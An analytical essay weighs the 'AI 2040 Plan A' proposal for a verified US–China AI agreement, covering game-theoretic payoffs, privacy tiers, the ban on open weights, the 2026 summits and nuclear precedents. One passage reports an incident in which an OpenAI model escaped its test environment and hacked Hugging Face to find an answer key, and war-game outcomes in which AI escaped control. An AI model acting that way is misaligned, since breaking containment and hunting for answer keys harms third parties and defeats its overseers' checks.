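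One author at the AI Futures Project replied that even improvised bargaining would improve on the present, but the present is a low standard. The first official US–China talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, made no meaningful progress, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, and the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted export controls lifted.

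In 2031, by contrast, both presidents would be arguing about the same published experiments. The project's *AI 2040 transparency plan* adds that officials who have to keep such evidence secret can consult few experts outside the companies they regulate, and those companies' employees have an obvious conflict of interest. The reply makes a convincing case that the presidents would be better informed, but a less convincing one that the world would be safer, because each could wreck the other's economy during the dispute.

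### Defaults and referees

*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the scenario's approach to research that one country dislikes: "we'll talk about it and perhaps agree to ban it". Such research therefore stays legal until the governments agree to stop it, which favours whoever is doing it. The capability ceiling instead restricts by default, because it stays in place until the United States and China agree to raise it.

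If new training methods had the same default as the ceiling, either government could have stopped the 2031 project at once, without a tiebreaker. Each could also veto a rival's harmless research, but would have less reason to if the ban also applied to its own companies, as it does in the scenario. Two governments that distrust each other might accept such a definite rule, though it would not settle every dispute.

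1a3orn doubts that the two main partners would accept any outside referee. With only two of them, nobody can break a tie, and neither would want to give other countries the deciding vote. But both have accepted a referee before, at least in trade, through the World Trade Organization (WTO), which is 1a3orn's example of a proper procedure.

A WTO member that believes another has broken the rules must first spend up to 60 days in talks. It can then ask for a panel, usually of three experts, whose ruling stands unless every member, including the winner, votes to reject it. If the loser does not comply, the winner may impose trade penalties in proportion to the harm. A case without an appeal is scheduled to take about a year.

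This procedure would improve on the 2031 phone call because independent experts would have to give reasons and the penalties would start far below the destruction of data centres. But a WTO panel cannot order a country to stop while it considers the case. By the time a panel ruled on the Chinese technique, another year of results would be public and nobody could withdraw them. WTO panels also apply existing rules, and a new kind of AI might not fit any of them. A version for AI would therefore need an automatic freeze on the disputed research and a standard written in advance, such as a ban on any method that invalidates the safety checks regulators rely on.

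The WTO's history also shows that a powerful member can disable a dispute procedure. The United States blocked new appointments to the WTO's appeals body, and by December 2019 too few judges remained to hear cases. In 2020 a panel ruled against American tariffs on Chinese goods. The United States appealed to the body it had disabled, which left the ruling without effect. A great power might do the same over superintelligence, where more is at stake than in a tariff dispute. A procedure would probably help most by settling the many smaller disputes before they reach the presidents.

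### Who else has a say

The Consortium includes other countries, but Scott Alexander describes them on Astral Codex Ten as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They follow the rules in return for access to AI, data centres on their territory and a share of future wealth. Alexander says their participation isn't strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI. That seems to underrate them, since the chip supply depends on ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan.

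One defender of the plan argued in the comments on 1a3orn's essay that a group of governments, some of them real democracies, is much less bad than a single global dictator. 1a3orn replied that China would object to any arrangement in which democracies could outvote it. 1a3orn also could not tell whether Plan A presents these countries' influence as a prediction or only as a hope. Their influence might grow with their share of the world's compute, but the plan does not allocate votes by compute.

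Inside each country, Plan A relies on legislatures, courts and the public to restrain regulators. Suppose an AI company complains that a corrupt regulator is punishing it for its politics, and the regulator replies that the company's model is dangerous. If the evidence is public, judges and voters can see who is right. This could work well in the United States, but published evidence is a much weaker check where judges and voters cannot remove officials who abuse their power. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes Krier asking whether the authors know how the Chinese state works, since they expect the public there to see what regulators are doing and why, but it does not answer him.

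### How much computing would be private

Plan A would keep customers' conversations out of the public research records, but companies would not necessarily delete them. "Zero data retention" is the term for deletion. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible business customers that it will not keep their prompts or the model's answers after processing a request.

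OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* explains that even under this promise, the company keeps images flagged as apparent child sexual abuse material for manual review, because the law requires it to report such material. Deletion also makes some misuse harder to detect, because existing checks cover each exchange separately and some serious risks become visible only across several. OpenAI is developing a system that it says can check across exchanges without giving up zero data retention.

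The AI Futures Project would divide AI use by risk.

- AI systems that do AI research would run inside the research data centres, under the tightest controls.
- Companies would have to keep records when AI systems build robots or chips, or do research relevant to engineered pandemics.
- Most other uses, such as chatbots, law and medicine, could have zero data retention, but only with models behind the frontier. Guards would carry some of the remaining conversations to the research data centres for safety researchers to study.

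A patient who wanted advice from the best available model might therefore have to accept that someone could keep a record of it.

The scenario also caps the amount of computing at each level of privacy. By 1a3orn's account, 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide could run with full zero data retention. Another 100 million could have a "probabilistic" version, which presumably means that companies would delete most conversations but not all. Up to 100 billion could run with no such protection. If companies used all three allowances, the fully private share would be

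100,000 / 100,100,100,000 ≈ 0.0001%,

or about one part in a million. Adding the probabilistic tier raises the protected share to 0.1%. The shares would be larger early on, when the world has less compute. The table assumes that the caps on private use stay the same throughout.

| Total compute (H100-equivalents) | Fully private | Fully or probably private |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million, the world's stock in early 2029 | 0.05% | 50% |
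| 5 billion, the American cap in 2032 | 0.002% | 2% |
| 100.1 billion, all three caps full | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

The private tier would be more useful than these percentages suggest. In Cankaya's example data-centre fleet, 200,000 chips answer about 17 billion requests a day. At that rate, the fully private tier could answer about 8.5 billion requests a day, roughly one for every person on Earth, and the probabilistic tier could answer about a thousand times as many. People could ask an older model an embarrassing medical question in private, but a business that ran on thousands of AI agents could not keep most of its work private. Plan A expects nearly the whole economy to run on such agents.

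### Who would protect the privacy rules

1a3orn fears that governments could read nearly everything that passes through AI systems, because inspectors would have physical access to the data centres' traffic. The sealed rooms Cankaya and others proposed for checking data could reduce this danger, but engineers have not finished them, and a government could still order a company in its territory to hand over its records.

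A deeper problem is that neither country has much incentive to enforce the other's privacy rules. China would watch American data centres closely for secret training, which would threaten it, but would have little reason to object if American officials read Americans' conversations. The United States would be unlikely to risk its own data centres over the privacy of Chinese citizens. 1a3orn points out that Plan A describes elaborate ways to hold governments to the limits on compute but none to hold them to zero data retention. Governments could drop the privacy rules without affecting the rest of the agreement.

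A commenter suggested that competition would help protect privacy, an obvious selling point for companies that cannot offer a smarter model than their rivals. European governments would also want to process state secrets on European AI without spying on one another, so they might build a reliable system of joint audits that ordinary customers could also use. 1a3orn doubts that foreigners would get access to it, and trusts small startups more than the regulators of Europe, China and the United States. Competition could restrain companies that wanted to collect data for themselves, but would do little if a government required every company on its territory to keep records.

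### The ban on open-weight models

Today people who distrust AI companies can use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Under Plan A, companies would stop training new open-weight models after 2030, to reduce the risk of misuse by terrorists and secret projects.

Few people run open-weight models at home, but 1a3orn compares them to strong encryption, which can protect people who rarely need it. If many ordinary people use encryption, a government cannot treat its use as a sign of guilt, and anyone who later becomes a target can switch to it. Open weights also let a medium-sized company keep its data on its own servers.

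The ban may take away less than this suggests if open-weight models will disappear anyway. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander notes that the latest open-weight models cost more than $100 million to train, and doubts that companies would give away models that cost $10 billion in 2030. 1a3orn also thinks open-weight models are unlikely to remain available throughout an intelligence explosion, but sees this as a reason to fight for them. Alexander calls the ban a real loss of freedom, although it would not involve searching anyone's computer.

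The AI Futures Project author who answered 1a3orn said Plan A would still work reasonably well without the ban and with a much larger share of private computing. This concession is significant but risky. When another commenter objected that terrorists would then engineer pandemics, a defender of the scenario agreed that they probably would eventually, but hoped the biological defences built in the early 2030s would prevent the worst outcomes. Allowing more private use of older models seems much safer than releasing the weights of expert-level ones.

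### Whether the controls invite authoritarian rule

Krier and Naam object to the whole arrangement. Krier argues that the state enabled the horrors of the past more often than commerce did, so moving power from AI companies to governments does not solve the problem of concentrated power. The proposed inspections would detect countries that cheat, but they would not prevent abuse by the governments that carry them out.

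In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, Naam says the proposals violate at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect free speech and bar unreasonable searches. He accepts that the authors want to prevent authoritarianism, but calls their proposals "profoundly authoritarian". He would prefer outside audits and a system that keeps power divided among companies and governments.

Mowshowitz thinks it is an exaggeration to compare limits on computing with the worst governments of the twentieth century. He also thinks Naam is comparing Plan A with a world in which AI advances at full speed and nothing goes badly wrong. If one company or government could control the only superintelligence, having no controls would also endanger freedom. That is a fair reply to anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but people who expect slower progress, as Naam does, would get very little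 in return for accepting the controls.

Alexander compares Plan A to the way the United States regulates addictive medicines such as Xanax. Their makers and sellers must register and undergo inspections, and this has not produced a police state. He guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile of American industries for regulatory burden to the 95th. Laptops and phones would be exempt, because training one frontier model on them would take 5–10% of all those in the world. If their production came close to double today's level, governments might limit it through tradable permits or require designs that cannot train AI.

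The comparison works well for rules about who may own AI chips but less well for rules about how they are used, because a Xanax inspector does not gain access to a citizen's business plans and political strategy. Alexander answers that companies already monitor conversations. Months before a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026, about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to tell the police about the killer's messages, and the company decided against it. He says only something like Plan A, with zero data retention for consumers, would end such monitoring. But the scenario provides full deletion for only a tiny share of computing, and automatic filters would still check those conversations for misuse.

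The AI Futures Project also argues that the US government already has most of the powers that worry Krier. It can look inside data centres. The president can take control of a company under the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial production in emergencies, or block a model with export controls. The group says Plan A would make such decisions more visible, since outsiders could check whether a model was more dangerous than its competitors.

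Some readers were unpersuaded, and one pointed out that a president loses political support by using these powers and that the government might lose in court. Another said officials can already demand recorded conversations when they have good reason to suspect a crime, and could lie about their reasons, but under Plan A they could get the data from the hardware without deceiving a company first. These are good objections, because a company that receives a demand can refuse it, sue or tell the press, and direct access would remove that obstacle.

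The authors' stronger argument is that Plan A would leave fewer people dependent on any one company. They predict that by 2035 about ten companies, spread across three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter as much compute as the leading company. If one government used AI to spread propaganda, its citizens might be able to check its claims with a foreign AI system.

Alexander is less optimistic. Foreign companies usually obey when the United States tells them to block American customers, and only people with some technical skill would bypass the block. Having more companies therefore protects better against a dominant company than against a determined government.

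### A version without the safeguards

A commenter called Thane doubts that the safeguards would survive the negotiations. Thane argues that for any plan that handles the dangers of AI while keeping power spread out, there is an otherwise identical plan that gives the power to those who carry it out, and that they would always prefer the second. Plan A says China would want the deal because it is losing the race, but China could equally well ask for a version without zero data retention.

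The *AI 2040 transparency plan* shows how easily this could happen. It includes an alternative called filtered transparency, in which researchers work inside a guarded area and the public sees reports that officials may have redacted. American and Chinese auditors could still verify the agreement. Governments would have a respectable reason to choose this option because, by the plan's guess, 47% of algorithmic progress would leak, compared with 67% under full openness. The plan also predicts that leading companies and much of the US executive branch would dislike full openness. If governments then kept the ban on open-weight models but dropped the privacy rules, they could still check on each other, but the public would have lost most of its protection. Alexander concedes that a less idealistic government could pass the parts of Plan A that concentrate power and leave out the rest.

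Thane overstates the case by treating each government as if it had a single will. An American president might want these powers, but members of Congress would know that a president from the other party could inherit them. The AI Futures Project author adds that governments could also abuse their power under every other plan, and that only a halt might plausibly carry less risk of surveillance. That is a reason to prefer Plan A to an uncontrolled race, but it does not make the safeguards harder to remove.

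Outside countries might have the best chance of protecting open research and their own citizens' privacy. They could refuse to host data centres or supply chipmaking equipment unless the agreement guaranteed both. They would have to insist on this before inspections began, while the United States and China still needed their help.

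## Whether the United States and China would agree

Plan A requires the United States and China to sign an agreement and keep to it under later leaders. Each government's choice depends on how dangerous it thinks the race is, how likely it thinks it is to win, and whether it expects the other to comply. A simple game with invented numbers helps separate these factors.

### A game of racing and restraint

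Suppose that each country can either race or hold back. Winning the race is worth 100, losing it is worth 0, and a deal in which both hold back is worth 60 to each. If anyone races, there is a chance *p* of a catastrophe that costs both countries 100, whoever caused it. A country that races alone wins unless the catastrophe happens. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. One country's average results are then:

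| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 60 | −100*p* |
| Race | 100 − 200*p* | 50 − 150*p* |

If the other country holds back, holding back is better when 60 exceeds 100 − 200*p*, which happens when *p* is above 0.2. If the other country races, racing is better by 50 − 50*p*, which is positive unless catastrophe is certain. This is because a country that holds back alone faces the same catastrophe and has no chance of winning.

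If the risk is below 0.2, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer the deal. Above 0.2, each does better by doing the same as the other. Neither then gains by racing if the other holds back, or by holding back if the other races, so two frightened governments could still race because neither trusts the other to stop. At a risk of 0.3, a country does better by holding back only if it thinks the other is at least 64% likely to do so. At 0.5, that threshold falls to 29%.

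Verification lowers these requirements. If inspectors have a 50% chance of detecting cheating in time, and the other country responds by racing too, holding back is the better reply to restraint once *p* exceeds about 0.09, instead of 0.2. If inspectors have an 80% chance, it is better at any risk above zero. The threat to race is believable because racing is the best reply to racing. A threat to destroy data centres is less believable. Good inspections can therefore make up for some disagreement about the danger, and somewhat weak inspections can be enough if the countries fear it strongly.

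The thresholds depend on the invented payoffs. If a deal is worth 60 when it goes well but carries the 15% risk of catastrophe that Kokotajlo gives Plan A, its average value is 36, and *p* has to exceed 0.32 for restraint to be the best reply to restraint. But officials may value victory at less than 100. If they put it at 70, because they fear what their own leader or an AI company would do with superintelligence, the original threshold falls from 0.2 to about 0.06.

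### What the United States would gain

Kokotajlo gave 80,000 Hours three separate reasons for an American national security official to want a deal. They are the risks of losing control of AI, losing democracy, and going to war with rivals who fear American superintelligence. He hoped that anyone who rejected two of these reasons might accept the third.

The argument about democracy doesn't require a belief in runaway AI. Many American officials want to beat China because the United States is a democracy and China is not, so they should also worry about a struggle between a president and a chief executive over who commands an army of superintelligent systems. Kokotajlo admits that the president and the heads of AI companies are the hardest people to persuade, since they might hope to win that struggle. He says that even they could lose, and that nearly everyone else has more to fear and less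 to gain. This is a good argument to make to a senator or a general, but it is weaker for the president, who negotiates the deal.

The United States would also make sacrifices. Kokotajlo calls total research transparency a serious concession to China, because American companies would give up their lead in algorithms. He told 80,000 Hours that the United States would keep its lead in compute, and that the scenario's deal locks in part of it. But by Forethought's figures, that lead would shrink from ten to one before the deal to less than two to one in 2040. American negotiators would probably see that they would be giving up most of both leads.

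Kokotajlo guesses that the United States is less likely than China to end up wanting a deal. He expects American leaders to take loss of control more seriously than Chinese leaders do, but also to feel that their lead makes it safe to continue.

### Whether China thinks it is behind

The country that is behind should find a deal more attractive. Suppose the United States would win an open race 80% of the time and both governments know it. At a risk of 0.05, racing is worth 71 to the United States and 14 to China, so a deal worth 60 is much better than racing for China but worse for the United States. The American government would prefer the deal only if it believed the risk was above about 0.11.

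Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that the Chinese government has much the same worries as the American one about the speed of change, disruption and extinction. He adds that an enforced tie would favour China because it is currently losing the race.

Kokotajlo thinks China's leaders probably do not take loss of control very seriously, and probably believe that China will prevail in the long run, in AI and in other fields. If they still believe both when a deal is offered, he expects them to refuse it. They might change their minds after more incidents like the one in July 2026, when an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, while looking for an answer key. Or they might conclude that the American advantage in compute will last and that superintelligence will arrive before China can catch up, in which case even a six-month American monopoly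 might seem intolerable to them.

The evidence on chips fits either view. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it could buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he thought the Chinese were probably many years behind. But a government that passes up better foreign chips to develop its own industry may well be planning for a long contest it expects to win.

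China may not see AI as a race that one country wins. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, says that artificial general intelligence is less central to leading Chinese developers' thinking and that China treats AI as a means rather than an end. Xi Jinping has urged the country to gain advantages in AI, but he has not spoken of winning or losing a war. If this is right, the game's payoffs of 100 and 0 describe Washington's view better than Beijing's. A government that sees no decisive prize has less reason to cheat on a deal, but also less reason to accept foreign inspectors to stop another country from winning one.

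A willing Chinese government might also struggle to prove that it was complying. Kokotajlo points out that smuggling could leave even Beijing unsure where all its chips are. American officials would probably suspect that the missing chips were in a secret project, and the deal could fail even though both sides wanted it. He says a deal depends more on China knowing where its chips are than on the United States knowing.

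### Whether any terms suit both

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Dave Friedman sees getting both countries to agree as the plan's central weakness. Access to American algorithms, time to catch up and a place near the frontier would attract Beijing, but he argues that these concessions are the most likely to make Washington refuse. If the terms instead preserved a decisive American advantage, Beijing would see them as containment. Both countries could fear the same catastrophe and still disagree about who should lead, who should set the limits and who should inspect military sites.

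Yishan, a commentator quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks China might accept equality with the United States in AI but never a deal that made American superiority permanent. Prakash, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, says China will not agree to stay behind and America will insist on staying ahead. Mowshowitz replies that if Yishan is right, there are probably no terms that both countries would accept, because even a wise and cooperative American government could not offer equality without getting a lot in return.

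The game suggests that agreement depends partly on what each side believes about its chances of winning. A deal worth 60 points to each country gives them 120 to divide. If the risk is 0.05 and both agree that the United States would win 80% of the time, the fallback values are 71 for the United States and 14 for China, or 85 in total. Many divisions would then leave both better off, such as 85 for the United States and 35 for China. But if each government thinks it would win 80% of the time, each will demand at least 71, and no division of 120 can satisfy both. With those beliefs, a deal is possible only if both put the risk above about 0.11.

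An unequal deal is also harder to keep. A country that receives 35 would do better by cheating whenever the risk was below about 0.33, unless inspectors were likely to catch it. The terms easiest for Washington to accept therefore need the best inspections in China.

Kokotajlo is not committed to particular terms. He told 80,000 Hours that negotiators could add and remove concessions until both sides were satisfied, and conceded that the scenario is vague about how the wider negotiations go and how much power other countries receive. That flexibility helps more with disputes over quantities, such as how many robots or chips each country may have, than with disputes over rank, because one country cannot be both clearly ahead of the other and equal to it. Ambiguous terms might still let each government describe the deal differently to its own public.

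### How quickly positions could change

Supporters of Plan A mostly answer that in a crisis, governments do things that looked impossible beforehand. Kokotajlo's main example is the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, which was out of the question until Hitler invaded the Soviet Union. He also cites the Trump administration, which attacked the idea of licensing AI, then used export controls to stop the release of a Claude model. Mowshowitz cites the cash payments and lockdowns of 2020, which hardly anyone expected that January.

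These examples show that sudden changes happen, but not that they happen in time. Kokotajlo says his team has run about 100 war games with various participants, and that in quite a few of them the United States and China agreed to shut down their data centres. Usually they agreed only after a superintelligent AI had escaped control, so the players raised their estimate of *p* too late to act on it. War games are weak evidence about real governments, but they show a problem with any plan that waits for a frightening event, because the event must be bad enough to change minds and mild enough to leave people in control.

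### The summits of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 before the end of November. Their first summit, in Beijing in May, led to a trade council to consider tariff cuts. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), the council first met about six months later, on 13 November.

AI was prominent at the second summit, in Washington in late September. Officials had prepared for it during trade talks the previous weekend, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described as candid and constructive. There the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). At the White House, Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, according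 to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

The summit produced two results on AI:

- The countries set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November.
- They agreed to open a channel between the two governments for AI incidents.

"Super intelligence" here is only Trump's preferred name for artificial intelligence in general. The White House said both sides had agreed to use it. But *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, and the Chinese one calls the same body the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as does Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The difference is harmless here. It would matter more in a treaty that limited AI systems by capability, because the two governments would need to agree on what the words meant.

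*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is also unclear what kinds of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. A hotline can still prevent a misunderstanding. For example, if an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network by accident, officials could explain before China treated the intrusion as an attack. But the channel doesn't require either country to reveal its training runs or stop anything.

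China's government called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). The American side quickly set limits. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

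The dialogue seems to have begun. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Bessent said on 11 November that the two countries had launched it. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but the date fits the timetable both governments had announced. The White House's phrase "next exchange" also suggests that it counted the September talks as the first. It is much less clear what the officials have achieved, and the only later results on AI are the leaders' own statements from Shenzhen.

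Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that they thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but that they "didn't get into the definition". BigGo Finance reports that on the same day he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it.

Bessent described a more specific result, saying the leaders agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. This commitment covers many more decisions than the 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. It is also much harder to check. An inspector cannot tell from outside whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation or simply approved it, and Bessent mentioned no inspections.

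The meeting did not stop the competition. Three days earlier, the United States had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. Bessent said American companies had to keep their technological lead, which he called the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He expected Trump and Xi to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

This is progress since the failed Geneva talks of 2024, because the presidents themselves now discuss AI and have named officials to continue the discussions. But none of the agreements requires either country to count chips, admit inspectors or limit training. In the game's terms, both governments have publicly accepted that *p* is above zero, but the American government still says that staying ahead is the best protection.

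### Pressure from other countries and voters

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Kratsios rejected global governance in September, which suggests that the current American administration would oppose such a framework. Guterres can convene governments and embarrass them, but he cannot make the United States and China accept inspections.

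Two weeks earlier, six countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signers included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web reported that they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Paris Call could still give companies practice in reporting incidents across borders, but it doesn't address the rivalry that Plan A is meant to control.

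American voters may have a stronger influence. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), by the pollster AP-NORC, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% said it was developing too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

These figures suggest that a president could find support for slowing down, but they do not measure support for letting Chinese inspectors into American data centres or publishing American research. A voter can want both slower AI and an American lead over China, and those wishes conflict in a negotiation. Kokotajlo thinks many Americans would support regulation whatever China did, which is one reason he now favours starting with domestic rules.

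Support for government intervention has also grown inside the industry. On the Lawfare podcast in August, Kokotajlo described a petition by 1,000 AI company employees, who said the government should be able to slow AI development and should coordinate with other governments. He said OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it, which he found very encouraging. A president who wanted a deal would face less resistance if the leading companies asked for it too, though companies that agree the government should have this power might still object to its use.

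### Three precedents from nuclear arms control

The Baruch Plan of 1946 is the closest precedent for a leading country offering to share control of a new technology. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear production, starting with uranium mining. It would license other uses and inspect sites in every country. No member of the Security Council could veto punishment for a violation. Once these controls were working, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of the ones it had.

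The Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, never took effect, so its verification was never tested. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy atomic weapons before setting up controls, and it objected to intrusive inspections and to losing its veto. Under the American terms, it would have opened its territory and given up its own bomb programme while the United States still had both bombs and the knowledge to make more. The Soviet Union abstained when the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan in December 1946, and the Security Council never adopted it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb less than three years later.

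The Soviet government refused because it was behind but expected to catch up, and Kokotajlo describes China's attitude in similar terms. Plan A suits such a rival better because each country would keep its own regulator and the leader would share its knowledge from the start, instead of after the controls were complete. But this moves the risk to the United States, which could have rebuilt a dismantled bomb but could not take back published algorithms. In 1946, American leaders would not share their knowledge before the controls were complete, even though they had no serious competitor.

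New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010, was a bargain between near equals. The United States and Russia could each deploy up to 1,550 strategic nuclear warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers. The two sides exchanged data twice a year, notified each other when they moved weapons, and could each inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. They carried out more than 300 inspections in all.

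New START's inspections worked well for nearly a decade between governments that distrusted each other, which is encouraging for Plan A. They stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023 over American support for Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026, after the two countries had used the one extension it allowed. It broke down because of a war unrelated to missile counts. A war over Taiwan could do the same to an AI agreement, probably with much less time to respond.

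The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had some of the most intrusive inspections that any country has accepted. Iran agreed to cut its installed centrifuges by about two-thirds, to enrich uranium only to 3.67%, far below weapons grade, and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. In return, the United States, the European Union and the UN lifted many of their sanctions. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency continuously monitored the enrichment plants, the uranium supply and the workshops that made centrifuge parts. They could also ask to visit undeclared sites, under a procedure that limited how long Iran could delay.

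The inspectors repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the main limits. After Donald Trump replaced Obama, the United States left the deal anyway in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. Obama had never submitted the deal to the Senate as a treaty, so Trump could abandon it without anyone's consent.

Any president who signed Plan A in 2029 would have a similar problem, because the deal would have to survive the elections of 2032 and 2036 before the scenario's handover in 2040. If each election had a 20% chance of bringing in a president who abandoned the deal, it would have a 64% chance of surviving both. A treaty would be harder to leave, but it would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and presidents have sometimes left treaties without seeking the Senate's approval.

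Kokotajlo expects Plan A to become more stable with time, because a country that left would lose all the data centres built since the deal began. The Iran deal had no such protection, since leaving it did little damage to the US economy. This is an advantage if each country believes that the other would enforce that loss. It does not help in the first year or two, when there would still be few new data centres and a new president could leave without losing much.

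In both agreements that took effect, the monitoring mostly worked until political decisions ended it. This suggests that a change of government is at least as likely to end Plan A as a failure of inspection.

### The odds of adoption

The AI Futures Project calls Plan A "plausible enough to aim for". Its authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%, in an estimate that 80,000 Hours published. Timewell, a website with a guide to the scenario, gives their range as 3–15%, with 25–50% for Plan D, the unrestrained race. The 5–20% and 3–15% ranges may cover different things, since a deal "something like" Plan A is easier to reach than Plan A itself.

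Kokotajlo has since become a little more hopeful. On a Lawfare podcast recorded on 3 August, the host said that the Hugging Face incident had led him to raise his estimate of the chance of Plan A from 15% to 18% and to cut Plan D from 30% to 20%. Most of the ten points taken from Plan D therefore went to plans other than Plan A.

Suppose a deal requires five things to go right: both governments come to fear the race, they find acceptable terms, the inspection equipment is ready, legislators agree, and all of this happens in time. If each has a 70% chance and they are independent, the chance of all five is about 17%. But they are not independent, because a serious but survivable disaster would make most of them more likely at once. The 17% figure is therefore probably too low if such a disaster happens and too high if it doesn't.

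Both of Kokotajlo's figures predate the autumn summits and METR's November report. The summits are a modest reason to raise the figures, since the two presidents have at least begun to discuss the subject. The report is a stronger reason to lower them, because it suggests that negotiators have less time than the scenario assumes, and the two governments have not yet defined the minimum guardrails they say they want.

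A partial agreement may be more likely than the full plan and still worth having. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, Greenblatt says Plan A should still work reasonably well if governments carry it out only partly or badly, because verification and strong transparency would achieve a lot by themselves. He does not expect Plan A to happen but thinks pushing for something like it is worthwhile.

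## National limits on automated AI research before any treaty

The United States can slow down its own AI companies without China's agreement. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he now thinks it should start by regulating AI at home, then see what China does. If Chinese companies raced ahead recklessly, the United States would propose a verified deal like Plan A.

Many people inside the companies want limits that apply to everyone. In the July petition *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees wrote that competition puts every company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing the whole industry. By mid-September, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had made their own commitments, which are the subject of the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means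 for the US, China, and humanity* (2026).

However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing as accepting outside evaluators but refusing to slow down unless the rest of the industry does. On his reading, the core of the company's business plan is to have AI systems improve their successors, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it can't do this. A national law would solve this problem among American companies by binding them all at once, but it would not bind Chinese companies.

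### Whether slowing America slows China

Kokotajlo calls much of Chinese AI progress "sort of parasitic" on American progress. Chinese companies can see which American bets succeed, such as Anthropic's heavy investment in coding agents, and copy them. Secrets leak, and he assumes that Chinese intelligence services have deeply penetrated the American AI companies. Chinese developers can also distil American models. He concludes that the most effective way to slow Chinese AI may be to slow American AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) agree in *How to pace the US frontier* that a slower American industry would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

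The AI Futures Project put the best Chinese models about four months behind the best American ones on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On tests of hacking ability, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, 6–7 months behind the best closed models. Copying would explain how Chinese companies stay so close with far fewer chips, but so would good independent research.

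Chinese companies do some research of their own. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs take up only 12% of research compute at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, another Chinese developer, compared with 10% at OpenAI. The rest goes mostly to experiments and other development work. If the Chinese companies only copied finished training methods, most of their research compute should go to the final runs. Some of the experiments may be attempts to reproduce American results, so these figures are only moderate evidence of independence.

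DeepSeek has both followed an American lead and developed methods of its own. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and hid the model's full chain of thought. Four months later, DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, trained with a reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek had published seven months before o1 came out.

How quickly China would catch up depends on how much of its progress comes from American results. Suppose China is six months behind and the United States cuts its pace by half. If all Chinese progress were independent, China would catch up in a year. If half of it slowed in step with American progress, catching up would take two years, and if four-fifths did, five years. With a 25% cut, these times would double. Nobody has measured how much Chinese progress depends on American results, and the share would not stay constant, because Chinese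 companies would have six months of American results to copy when the slowdown began and fewer as they caught up.

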